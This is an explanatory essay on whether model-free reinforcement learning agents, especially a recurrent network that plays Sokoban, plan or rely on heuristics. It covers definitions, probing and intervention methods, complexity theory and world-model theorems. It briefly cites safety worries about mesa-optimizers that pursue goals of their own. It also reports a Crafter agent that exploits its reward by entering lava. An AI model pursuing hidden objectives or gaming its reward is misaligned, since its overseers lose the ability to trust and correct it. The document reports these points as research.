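# Do model-free reinforcement learning agents learn to plan, or learn heuristics that look like planning?

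## What planning and heuristics mean for an agent trained without a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward in future. Researchers usually divide the methods into model-based and model-free. Model-based methods give the agent a model of its environment, or train one, and use it to predict what an action would lead to. Model-free methods train the agent's behaviour from reward alone, without adding a model or a procedure for consulting one.

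Some model-free agents act as if they think ahead, although on the traditional view only model-based agents plan. The best-studied of them plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one careless push can make the level unsolvable. It solves nearly all ordinary levels. Training may have produced a planning procedure that nobody designed into the network, or it may have produced a large set of heuristics whose results resemble planning. Some of the interest in this question comes from AI safety researchers, who worry about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search for actions that score well on an objective of their own. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning.

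### Learning from reward, with and without a model

An agent's policy is its rule for acting: given what the agent has observed so far, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. The return from time t is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. A value function estimates the return to expect from a given situation. Actor-critic training uses both: the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. After the agent has acted, the training algorithm compares the return g that followed with the critic's estimate v, and shifts the policy's weights in the direction

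(g − v) ∇ log π(a | h)

where π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gave to action a after the history of observations h. If the outcome beat the estimate, the action becomes more likely in that situation, and if the outcome fell short, less likely. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the original Sokoban agent in this way.

"Model-free" describes only how a network is trained. The training formula has no term for predicting the next observation, but the network may still learn a transition model, meaning knowledge of which state follows a given state and action, if that knowledge helps it earn reward.

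Unlike a model-free agent, DeepMind's MuZero plans with a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three trained parts. A representation function turns the observations so far into an internal state. A dynamics function takes an internal state and a hypothetical action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A prediction function outputs a policy and a value for any internal state. Before each move, MuZero uses these parts to run Monte Carlo tree search. It follows a promising line of hypothetical actions, evaluates the state at the end, updates its statistics for every action along the line, and starts again from the present position. It does this 800 times per search in board games and 50 times in Atari games, then picks an action with probability proportional to how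 often the search visited it. MuZero's designers wrote the search procedure themselves, so we don't need to inspect the network to know that MuZero plans.

The distinction between planning and heuristics is unclear even for MuZero, which searches with a learned model. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation, so that the network's policy alone chose the action, MuZero still played Atari games well. They took this as a sign that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

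### What counts as planning

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They looked for an agent that copes with unfamiliar layouts, learns from modest amounts of data, and does better when it has more time to compute before acting. They chose this approach after asking whether a deep network that imitates a planner's choices almost perfectly should be excluded because it performs no explicit look-ahead. Their definition lets researchers measure planning from an agent's behavior, but it makes planning hard to distinguish from heuristics, because a set of heuristics with the same effects would count as planning. Later work has returned to studying the mechanism inside the agent.

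In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study decision-time planning, which an agent does to choose its present action. They set aside background planning, which uses a model during training to improve the policy. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts.

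Bush and colleagues' definition of planning is close to older ones. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. In neuroscience, Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Reinforcement learning researchers normally also require an explicit world model, but Bush and colleagues do not. Under their definition, the agent must predict the consequences of its actions, but it can use any method to do so.

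*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes representing a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if a simple model, such as a linear classifier, can read the future actions from the network's internal state with good accuracy, and if altering that state changes the later actions to match the altered reading. To count as searching, an agent must also generate several plans, evaluate the predicted outcome of each and select the one with the highest value, though the plans may be partial and the evaluation rough.

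The definitions lead to different conclusions in ordinary cases. Suppose an agent has to cross a town. It sketches one route, predicts that the route will run into a closed bridge, redraws that stretch and sets off. It never considers two routes at once. Bush's team would call this planning, since the agent forms a plan, judges it by its consequences and acts on it. Taufeeque's team would find a causally represented plan but no search. Now suppose another agent has memorised a complete route for every starting point and loads the right one into memory when it sets off. It too has a causally represented plan, since editing the stored route would change where it goes. But Bush's team would deny that it plans, because it evaluates nothing when it acts.

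Both teams studied networks of the same design. Bush and colleagues conclude that their network plans by something resembling a search from both ends at once, while Taufeeque and colleagues report, with low confidence, that theirs does not search as they define it. The disagreement is partly over definitions. Bush's team count avoiding or repairing a bad plan as a sign of evaluation, whereas Taufeeque's team looked for rival plans with a value attached to each.

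A heuristic maps features of the current situation to an action or a value without predicting what would happen next. An example is "never push a box into a corner." The agent learns this rule in training because of what such pushes lead to, but it predicts nothing when it follows the rule.

Planners use heuristics too. Taufeeque and colleagues computed optimal Sokoban solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm that uses a quick estimate of the remaining distance to decide which unfinished solution to extend. Their estimate was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. MuZero's policy and value predictions guide its tree search in much the same way. So finding heuristics inside an agent does not show that the agent fails to plan. The heuristic hypothesis is the stronger claim that the agent chooses actions using heuristics alone, and that no step of its computation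 predicts an action's consequences.

### Working out consequences and computing in sequence

Whether an agent works out consequences at all is a separate question from its serial depth, the number of computation steps that must happen one after another before it acts. People often merge the two by picturing planning as slow, step-by-step thought and heuristics as instant reactions, but there are examples of every combination.

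| | Mostly serial | Mostly parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Works out consequences | Monte Carlo tree search, where each simulation starts from the results of earlier ones | Value iteration, which updates the estimate for every state at once |
| Does not work out consequences | A long chain of fixed rules, each reading the output of the one before | A bank of pattern detectors that inspect the scene together and vote for an action |

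Value iteration is a textbook planning algorithm. It starts with a value of zero for every state and then repeats one update everywhere:

V_new(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ V_old(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Imagine a corridor with an exit at one end, a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and γ = 0.9. After one sweep the square beside the exit has the value 1 and all others still have 0. After two sweeps the next square has 0.9, and after three sweeps the one beyond it has 0.81. The agent then walks towards the higher number. The method uses a transition model and works out what actions lead to, so it is planning on any ordinary understanding.

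However, it never produces an explicit route or compares one route with another, so it fits neither working definition well. A researcher who finds no list of alternative plans in a network has ruled out only one family of planning algorithms.

The corridor also shows that serial depth limits how far ahead a parallel planner's computation reaches. All squares update together, but the exit doesn't affect the value of a square five steps away until the fifth sweep. This matters for neural networks because one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of a grid, can carry out one sweep. Schrittwieser and colleagues mention earlier "value iteration networks" built on that correspondence.

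An agent can compute in many sequential steps without predicting any state. For example, it might count the open squares around it, use the count to pick a list of landmarks, use the list to pick one landmark, and use that landmark's bearing to pick a direction. A designer could extend this chain to a hundred steps, each using the result of the one before, without adding a predicted state.

The distinction between planning and heuristics affects how much we can conclude from a popular test, which gives the agent extra computation before it moves. Thomas Bush, in the blog post *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, reasons that iterative planning would become more accurate with extra time, whereas a heuristic lookup would not necessarily. That is right about a lookup that finishes in one step, but a chain of rules that needs more steps than the agent normally gets before a move would also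 improve. Improvement on this test is therefore good evidence of useful serial computation, but weaker evidence that the computation evaluates the consequences of actions.

### Sokoban

All these teams use a version with an eight-by-eight playing area, four boxes and four targets. Guez's and Taufeeque's teams add a surrounding wall, which makes the board ten by ten, but Bush's team does not. The player moves up, down, left or right, and stepping into a box pushes it one square unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target.

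Greedy play also fails in less obvious ways. Bush and colleagues built levels in which one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, while another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. To solve the level, the agent has to move that box out of the way first and come back to it later. The rule "push a box onto a target when you can" fails here, although it works well in many other levels.

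The agent receives −0.1 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. The scheme comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber and colleagues, 2017). The step penalty encourages speed, and the −1 stops the agent from collecting points by pushing the same box on and off a target. Guez and colleagues (2019) and Bush and colleagues both give the step penalty as −0.01. That figure is probably a mistake in the 2019 paper, because Guez's team say they follow the 2017 scheme, and Taufeeque and colleagues, who replicated the work closely, use −0.1. The size of the penalty matters for later arguments about wasted moves. At −0.1 per step and a limit of 120 steps, an agent that never finishes loses 12 points, more than the bonus for solving the level.

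All three Sokoban studies set the discount factor γ to 0.97. The median solution of a training level takes 30 steps, so at the start of such a level the +10 reward for finishing is worth about 4 (0.97 to the power 30 is roughly 0.40). The reward for placing a single box five moves from now is worth about 0.86. Training therefore favours passing up an early box in order to finish, provided the network can detect when placing that box would prevent it from finishing.

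Guez and colleagues also released the levels as a collection called Boxoban, which has 900,000 ordinary ("unfiltered") training levels and separate test levels. The medium set contains levels that a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard set contains 3,332 levels that a stronger network failed to solve. The test levels do not occur in training, so an agent that had only memorised solutions would fail them.

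### The DRC(3,3) network and its training

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network: it carries a memory from one step to the next, and trained gates control what it keeps. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid. In the Sokoban agent every square of the board has its own place in the memory, with 32 numbers, or channels, in each layer's cell state. The same filter, three squares by three, updates every place from itself and its neighbours. The update is

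c_new = f · c_old + i · tanh(u), and h = o · tanh(c_new)

where c is the cell state, h is the layer's output and u is the proposed new content. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1 in the standard design, and set how much old content to keep, how much new content to admit and how much to pass on.

In DRC(3,3) the first number gives the layers and the second the repetitions. Choosing one action goes as follows.

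1. Two convolutional layers encode the picture of the board as a grid of 32 channels.
2. The bottom ConvLSTM layer updates its memory from the encoded picture, its own previous output and the previous output of the top layer. The middle layer then updates from the bottom layer's new output, and the top layer from the middle one's. Each layer has its own weights and also receives the encoded picture directly.
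3. The network runs this stack three times on the same picture, with the same weights each time. Each run is called a tick.
4. After the third tick, a layer of 256 units reads the whole grid at once and produces a score for each action and a value estimate.
5. The agent acts, a new picture arrives, and the memory carries over.

The network runs its three layers once in each of three ticks, so it performs nine layers of sequential computation per action. Each layer updates all squares in parallel, but its filters cover only adjacent squares, so local information travels one square per layer. A shortcut called pool-and-inject spreads information faster by sending averages and maxima over the whole board to every square at the next tick. Because the memory persists between actions, the tenth action can draw on ninety layers of computation.

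This network has no built-in simulator, search tree or place to store plans, but its architecture suits Sokoban. It has one memory location per square, and its filters are as local as the game's rules. Bush argues that this layout lets the recurrent state serve as an implicit model of the environment, and acknowledges that it makes the agent especially well placed to learn to plan in Sokoban. If the agent does learn to plan, that would show that model-free training can produce planning, but it would be weaker evidence about networks with different architectures.

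The network is tiny by current standards. Taufeeque and colleagues count 1,285,125 parameters. The 2019 paper lists about 2 million for the same design, but its authors confirmed to Taufeeque's team that the two networks are similar in size and that some of the printed figures were typographical errors.

All three teams trained with IMPALA, an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent collect experience while a central learner updates the weights and corrects for the copies being slightly out of date. Their set-ups otherwise differ. Bush and colleagues trained for 250 million steps on a symbolic 8×8 board and allowed the agent to stand still; their agent solves 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained for about 2 billion steps on a 10×10 image and allowed only the four moves; their agent solves 99.3%. "The Sokoban agent" therefore refers to several separately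 trained networks, and findings may differ because the networks do.

For comparison, the teams also trained a ResNet, a feed-forward network that passes information through its layers once per move and keeps no memory between moves. The one Taufeeque and colleagues trained has nine blocks of three convolutions each and 3.07 million parameters. It has more layers per action than the DRC and reaches 97.9% on ordinary test levels. Such a network cannot store the intermediate results of planning from one move to the next, as Guez and colleagues point out, so it has to do any planning within a single pass.

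### Reading a network's state and changing it

Researchers cannot tell a planner from an agent with a good enough set of rules by behaviour alone, so they look at activations, the numbers that a network computes as it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from these activations. For each possible answer k, the probe computes a score, w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights, and it returns the answer with the highest score. Training the probe does not change the network.

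Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict in which direction the agent will next push a box off a given square, with "never" as a possible answer. They ran the agent through thousands of levels, recorded its activations at each step, and filled in the correct answers afterwards from what the agent did. Each probe's only input is the 32 activations at that square. With five possible answers, the probe has 160 weights, which gives it little capacity to work out the answer itself.

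The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Researchers therefore report the macro F1 score. For each answer, this score combines precision (the share of squares the probe labels "up" that really are "up") with recall (the share of true "up" squares the probe finds). It then averages over the answers, so that rare directions count as much as "never". Researchers also train the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. If that probe does equally well, the information was already easy to read from the input, and the score is not evidence that the network computed it.

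A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. The activations also contain the layout of the board, so a probe could probably learn to read from them how many boxes stand on the left half, even if no later layer uses that count. Mistaking presence for use is easier with future actions than with most things, because an agent that runs on fixed rules behaves predictably. The features that trigger its rules also predict its later moves, even if it has no plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe read their agent's future movements fairly well, but edits based on the probe seldom changed what the agent did.

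A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. The experimenter changes the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. In the simplest form, the experimenter adds the probe's weights for an answer, w_k, to the activations at a square, g, so that the probe decodes "push right" from g + w_k where it used to decode "push up". The test succeeds only if the box then goes right, because any large disturbance can disrupt a network's behaviour. For the same reason, Bush and colleagues compare their edits with random ones of similar size.

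A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The edit may have been too weak to have an effect, or so strong that it pushed the activations outside the range seen in training. The network may also hold the same information in several places. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, edited one square at a time and suspect that the neighbouring squares still carried the old plan.

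Even a successful intervention on a finished plan establishes only that the plan guides action. Editing the memorised route across town would redirect the agent that stored it, just as it would redirect an agent that had compared a hundred alternatives. To learn whether an agent arrived at its plan by predicting consequences, researchers have to study how its computations form the plan.

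## What theory says about when a model-free agent would plan

Whether an agent plans depends on its internal computation, but researchers can narrow down the possibilities before examining it. A network's depth limits how much it can compute before each move, and the reward scheme determines whether that computation earns more reward. Recent theorems also show that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must contain information about how its environment behaves, whether or not it uses that information to plan.

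### What a network of fixed depth can compute

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban, on boards of unlimited size, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nearly all computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the size.

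A convolutional network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of work for every square, so it always chooses its move in polynomial time. Some levels need exponentially many moves, and no player could finish those in practice. But even deciding whether a level has a reasonably short solution is NP-hard. If P and NP differ, as is commonly believed, any such agent must fail on some levels with short solutions as levels grow, so its policy is at least partly approximate.

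The same limit applies to MuZero, which runs a fixed number of simulations per move. A planner with limited computation makes mistakes on hard problems, just as a set of heuristics does, so the limit is not an argument against planning.

Fixed depth imposes a stricter limit. Theorists model a network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision as a constant-depth threshold circuit, in which each gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. The class of problems such circuits can solve, called TC⁰, includes addition, multiplication and sorting, because these split into parts that can run in parallel. Theorists conjecture that TC⁰ excludes tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before, such as following a long chain of instructions. Widening the network would not help much with these tasks, but adding layers would, as would letting the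 network store intermediate results and read them back. Written reasoning adds serial depth to a language model in the same way.

These theorems concern boards that grow without limit, but the experiments use boards of a fixed size. An eight-by-eight area with four boxes allows at most about 38 million arrangements of boxes and player for each layout of walls, few enough for an ordinary computer to search them all. The theorems therefore do not rule out a small network solving every level in the test sets. But the network has only about 1.3 million parameters, so it cannot store the right move for every position in every layout and has to compute or approximate moves instead.

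### Value iteration in a corridor

Each convolutional layer can carry out one sweep of value iteration, so a few sweeps show what a network could compute in a few layers. The example is a corridor of twelve squares, this time with a door at each end. Leaving by the left door earns 1, leaving by the right door earns 5, and leaving by either door ends the game. Every value starts at zero, and γ = 0.9. The table gives the value of each square after a given number of sweeps.

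| Sweeps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.39 | 2.66 | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
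| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.94 | 2.15 | 2.39 | 2.66 | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.94 | 2.15 | 2.39 | 2.66 | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.65 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 5.00 |

Each sweep carries information about the larger prize one square further left. For an agent on square 3, the best move after nine sweeps seems to be left, worth 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. The tenth sweep uses the new value of square 4, and going right becomes worth 0.9 × 2.15 = 1.94. With too few sweeps here, the agent confidently prefers the wrong door.

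Suppose that a DRC(3,3) network ran one sweep in each of its layers, though the real network may not work this way. It applies nine layers per action, so convolution can carry information at most nine squares before the agent moves. An agent on square 3 would step left. But its memory keeps the results of those nine sweeps, and the network runs nine more before the next action, so on square 2 the agent would turn around and walk to the right-hand door. The mistake would add two moves. An agent that started on square 1 would leave by the left door immediately and could not correct its mistake, much like a Sokoban agent that pushes a box into a corner too early.

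Nine layers are enough to carry a signal between any two squares in an eight-by-eight area of a Sokoban board, because the filters cover diagonal neighbours and walls do not block them. The nine-square limit matters for computations that have to follow a route step by step. A winding box route of fifteen squares would need more than one action's worth of layers if each layer extended it by one square.

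The pooling path avoids the distance limit, but it carries only averages and maxima over the whole board. If one channel marked targets not yet assigned a box, its maximum could signal to every square within a tick that such a target existed, but not where it was or whether a box could get there. So pooling could help the network coordinate a plan, but it would not replace the sweeps.

In this corridor, the rule "walk towards the larger prize" also picks the same move on every square as twelve sweeps of value iteration, and it takes one step to compute. The rule fails in a corridor of thirty squares, because the right-hand prize is worth only 5 × 0.9²⁹, or about 0.24, from square 1, and the agent should take the adjacent prize of 1 instead. An observer who watched the agent only in the shorter corridor could not tell whether it was planning or following the rule.

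### What extra computation makes possible

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this sort of contrast in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a policy as a program (formally, a Turing machine) with limited running time that reads a description of the state and outputs one of two actions. Their first theorem says that for any time limit t(n), where n is the length of the state's description, there is a task on which some policy with a limit of about t(n) is optimal, while every policy whose limit grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n) does arbitrarily worse.

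The proof constructs a task that defeats fast policies. Each state contains the code of a program, followed by padding. The correct action is the opposite of what that program would output when given the state, if it finishes in time. A fast policy is a program, so some states contain its code, and its action in those states is wrong by construction. A slower policy has time to simulate the program and give the opposite answer. Each mistake carries a penalty of R, which the task's designer can make arbitrarily large.

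In this construction an episode lasts one step, so the agent has no later actions to plan. The extra time helps because it allows a longer calculation. The theorem therefore supports the value of serial computation in general, and planning is only one use of it.

The second theorem concerns generalization. Each correct action now shortens the padding by one symbol, and a wrong action ends the episode without reward. Training uses only short strings, of which there are finitely many, so a fast policy can store all the answers and score perfectly. That policy fails on infinitely many longer strings, while the policy that computes its answers continues to succeed. The theorem proves that such tasks exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It also uses Turing machines, although according to the paper, Boolean circuits would resemble modern networks more closely.

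Ghugare and colleagues accompanied the proofs with experiments on 31 tasks. Their network applies one small recurrent block up to ten times before each action, reusing the same weights, so extra computation adds no parameters. In Lights Out, pressing a switch flips its neighbours and the agent must reach a given pattern. On the four-by-five version, the network that applied the block ten times succeeded in 72.3% of training tasks, against 0.3% for a deep residual network and 1.6% for a shallow one. In Boxpick, where an agent carries boxes to targets on a six-by-six grid, the residual network came close to the recurrent network on some tasks, with 98.8% against 99.6% on one, but it had about 3 million parameters to the recurrent network's 500,000. On test tasks with longer solutions than any in training, the recurrent network beat the shallow network on all six tasks and the residual network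 on four.

A further experiment separated the effect of better exploration from that of better use of experience. An agent with one recurrent step collected the data, and a second agent with more steps trained on the same data. The improvement was largest when the second agent had five steps. The data already contained most of the experience needed for good play, but the one-step agent could not turn it into a good policy.

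None of this shows that the recurrent networks plan. In Lights Out, the order of presses doesn't matter and pressing a switch twice undoes it, so the puzzle reduces to a set of linear equations modulo 2. A network could solve these by elimination, one variable at a time, without predicting any future board. Such a network would still benefit from extra steps and generalize to longer solutions.

### When reward favours thinking

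The ability to run a long computation helps an agent only if training teaches the agent to use it. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked when reward alone would lead an agent to spend time thinking. They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a reinforcement learning task, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. They add thought states, thought actions, and a rule for how a thought action changes the thought state. At each step the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action earns no reward and leaves the environment unchanged, but it uses up a step, so discounting reduces the value of every later reward.

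In this "thought MDP" the optimal policy never thinks. Suppose an optimal policy in environment state s and thought state τ took k thought actions, arrived in thought state τ*, and only then acted. Its value would be

v(s, τ) = γᵏ v(s, τ*)

which is less than v(s, τ*). But the policy could simply do in τ what it already does in τ* and save the k steps, so it was not optimal after all. The proof needs rewards that are never negative, since an agent facing only losses might think forever to put them off. It also needs some positive reward to be within reach from every state.

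Learning can still pass through a stage of thinking, because a half-trained policy is not optimal. Policy improvement, the step that nearly all reinforcement learning methods approximate, picks whichever option looks best if the agent then goes on behaving as it does now. It picks a thought action leading to τ′ only when

γ v(s, τ′) > r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′, τ)] for every ordinary action a

For policy improvement to introduce a thought action, the agent must already behave better in the new thought state than in the present one, by enough to offset the delay. Hanna and Corrado prove that v(s, τ′) exceeds v(s, τ) whenever policy improvement introduces such an action.

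Their example is a row of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end and two thought states. Initially, the agent always walks away from the reward in the bad thought state and towards it in the good one. At a square where the good policy is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, an agent in the bad thought state can get 0.9 × 0.66 ≈ 0.59 by thinking first, which switches it to the good state. Stepping right without switching is worth nothing, because the agent would then turn back. The first round of policy improvement therefore teaches the agent to switch thought states. After four rounds, it walks straight to the reward from nearby squares but still thinks first when it starts far away. After ten rounds, it has stopped thinking.

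Thinking emerges here because the initial policy already contained a good way of behaving and the agent only needed to trigger it. Hanna and Corrado tested the same idea on a five-by-five grid. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that wandered between two corners and output a special symbol for each destination before walking to it. They then rewarded the network for visiting both corners in order. The pretrained network that could output the symbols learned the task much faster than a pretrained one that could not, and networks without pretraining never learned it. The successful agent output the symbol for the first corner, walked there, then did the same for the second. It used its own outputs to choose between two habits, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it predicted where either would lead. Hanna and Corrado describe their model of thinking as having no forward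 prediction or search.

The proof that optimal agents never think also assumes that the policy can freely assign any action to any state, which real networks can't do. Under this assumption, the agent could have known from the start anything it could find out by thinking. Ghugare and colleagues show that this is not always possible for a policy with limited computing time. If the network has too few layers to find the right push in one pass, it cannot learn to produce the result of a longer calculation in that pass. Hanna and Corrado leave agents with limited capacity to future work.

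The Sokoban network fits the model only in part. Its nine layers run before every action, so planning inside them doesn't reduce reward, and training can favour it as soon as it improves the choice of move. The agent can compute for longer only by taking extra moves. With a step penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.97, an extra move at the start of a typical level lowers the return by 0.1 plus 3% of the finishing bonus, whose discounted value at that point is about 4, for a total of roughly 0.22. If we count only that bonus as a benefit, the extra move is worthwhile when it raises the chance of solving the level by more than about five percentage points. Such a gain seems plausible when the next push could make the level unsolvable, but unlikely when the agent is walking across an empty room.

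### What a capable agent must know

To plan by prediction, an agent needs to know what its actions lead to. Researchers often call this knowledge a world model, though they use the term loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it covers learned simulators and video generators, and even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. The theorems below concern the narrower idea of a transition model, which gives the probability P of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

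Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals determines such a model through its behaviour. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent, in which every state can lead back to every other and the rules never change. The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed policy for it. Goals may be sequences, such as "reach this state, then take that action, then return", or a choice between sequences. For every goal of up to n stages, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem then says that an outsider who sees only the policy can estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

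√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5, an agent that is perfect on goals of up to 101 stages gives an error of at most 0.07. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.10, so the length of the goals it can handle matters more than how close it comes to the best possible success rate.

The proof infers transition probabilities from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time, and the agent must push it ten times, returning to the door after each attempt. It can choose between two goals, "the door opens at most r times" and "the door opens more than r times". With r = 6, a good agent chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance. With r = 7, it switches to "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. From the switch at seven, an observer can infer that the probability is close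 to 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole transition model.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the very next state need not encode any transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. In a small test with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered good models from agents that failed some goals completely, as long as average performance on long goals was high.

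The theorem does not apply to the Sokoban agent, for two reasons. The agent has a single kind of goal, so an observer cannot offer it bets. Many moves in Sokoban are also irreversible, while the theorem requires a way back from every state. The theorem also leaves open the case of partly hidden environments, which *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes up.

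A second line of work starts from what an agent expects to earn. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s. When each action has one certain outcome, the Bellman equation says that Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′), and *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) rearranges it:

V(s′) = ( Q(s, a) − R(s, a) ) / γ

In the twelve-square corridor, going right from square 6 has a Q-value of 2.66. Dividing by 0.9 gives 2.95, and only square 7 has that value, so the action must lead to square 7. If the corridor were two squares wide, two squares would have the value 2.95 and the calculation would not show which one the action leads to, so one set of values can fit several different worlds.

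Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that additional goals can remove the ambiguity. Two squares at the same distance from one goal are usually at different distances from another, so the distances to several goals can together identify a square. Their method, P-learning, starts with a guessed transition model and computes the Q-values the agent should have if the guess were right. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch with the Q-values the agent actually learned.

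How many goals this takes depends on the environment. If there are finitely many states and outcomes are certain, one goal is enough for almost every possible reward function. The exceptions include some natural reward functions, such as one that gives a reward only at the exit of a maze. If outcomes are random, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states. Fewer goals were often enough in experiments. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a two-jointed arm to four positions and recovered an accurate model of its motion, even though the learned Q-values were rather inaccurate. Across networks of different sizes, those with higher returns almost always had more accurate models (the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98).

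The researchers then ran value iteration on the recovered model to find policies for goals the agent had never met, such as reaching a given joint speed. These policies were close to optimal, but the original agent did not do this planning itself. The method also needs Q-values and a fully observable environment. The Sokoban networks learn a value for each state rather than for each action, so the result does not directly apply to them.

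### A value function in Crafter

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for this kind of knowledge in a trained agent. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, where the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 when it gains health and minus 0.1 when it loses health. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The agent learned by PPO, a common actor-critic method, and had no memory between steps.

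The test changes one feature of a situation, holds the rest fixed, and compares the critic's value estimates. It used 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond, each in four versions, with or without the diamond and with or without the pickaxe. The critic should value the version with both most highly, and it did in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. The corresponding test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, gave the expected result in 87.7% of cases. The critic valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases. It also usually valued nearby water most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

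Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model. They reason that a critic that had learned only correlations would give a high value to any diamond, with or without a pickaxe. Their test rules out that simple correlation, but a critic could also pass by learning to add value when a diamond and an iron pickaxe are both present. Training on reward would teach this rule, since the reward follows only when both are present. Because the test compares values and doesn't measure whether the critic can predict the next state, it cannot distinguish a transition model from a well-chosen combination of features. It also covers only one training run.

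The same study found that the critic uses the agent's inventory to estimate how much reward remains, giving lower values when the inventory is fuller. Swapping inventories between early and late moments of an episode changed the estimates in the expected direction in 89% of 10,000 pairs. This heuristic is sensible because each achievement gives a reward only once. But it can outweigh an item's usefulness in the critic's estimates. A wood pickaxe lets the agent mine stone, yet the critic usually gives a lower value to a scene with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same scene without the pickaxe.

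In 69% of episodes the agent died by walking into lava, nearly always when food, water or energy was almost gone. Starvation reduces reward bit by bit, while lava ends the episode without a penalty. The agent may have foreseen a slow death and chosen a quick one, but training would also strengthen a simple habit of entering lava when supplies are low, since episodes that ended that way lost less reward. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying and retrained the agent, the behaviour disappeared, as both explanations predict.

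### Having a transition model without planning with it

In PPO, the critic's estimates guide training, but only the policy chooses actions. So even if the critic contained a perfect transition model, that would not show that the agent uses one to choose actions. Richens and colleagues likewise state that their result proves the policy encodes a model but leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan.

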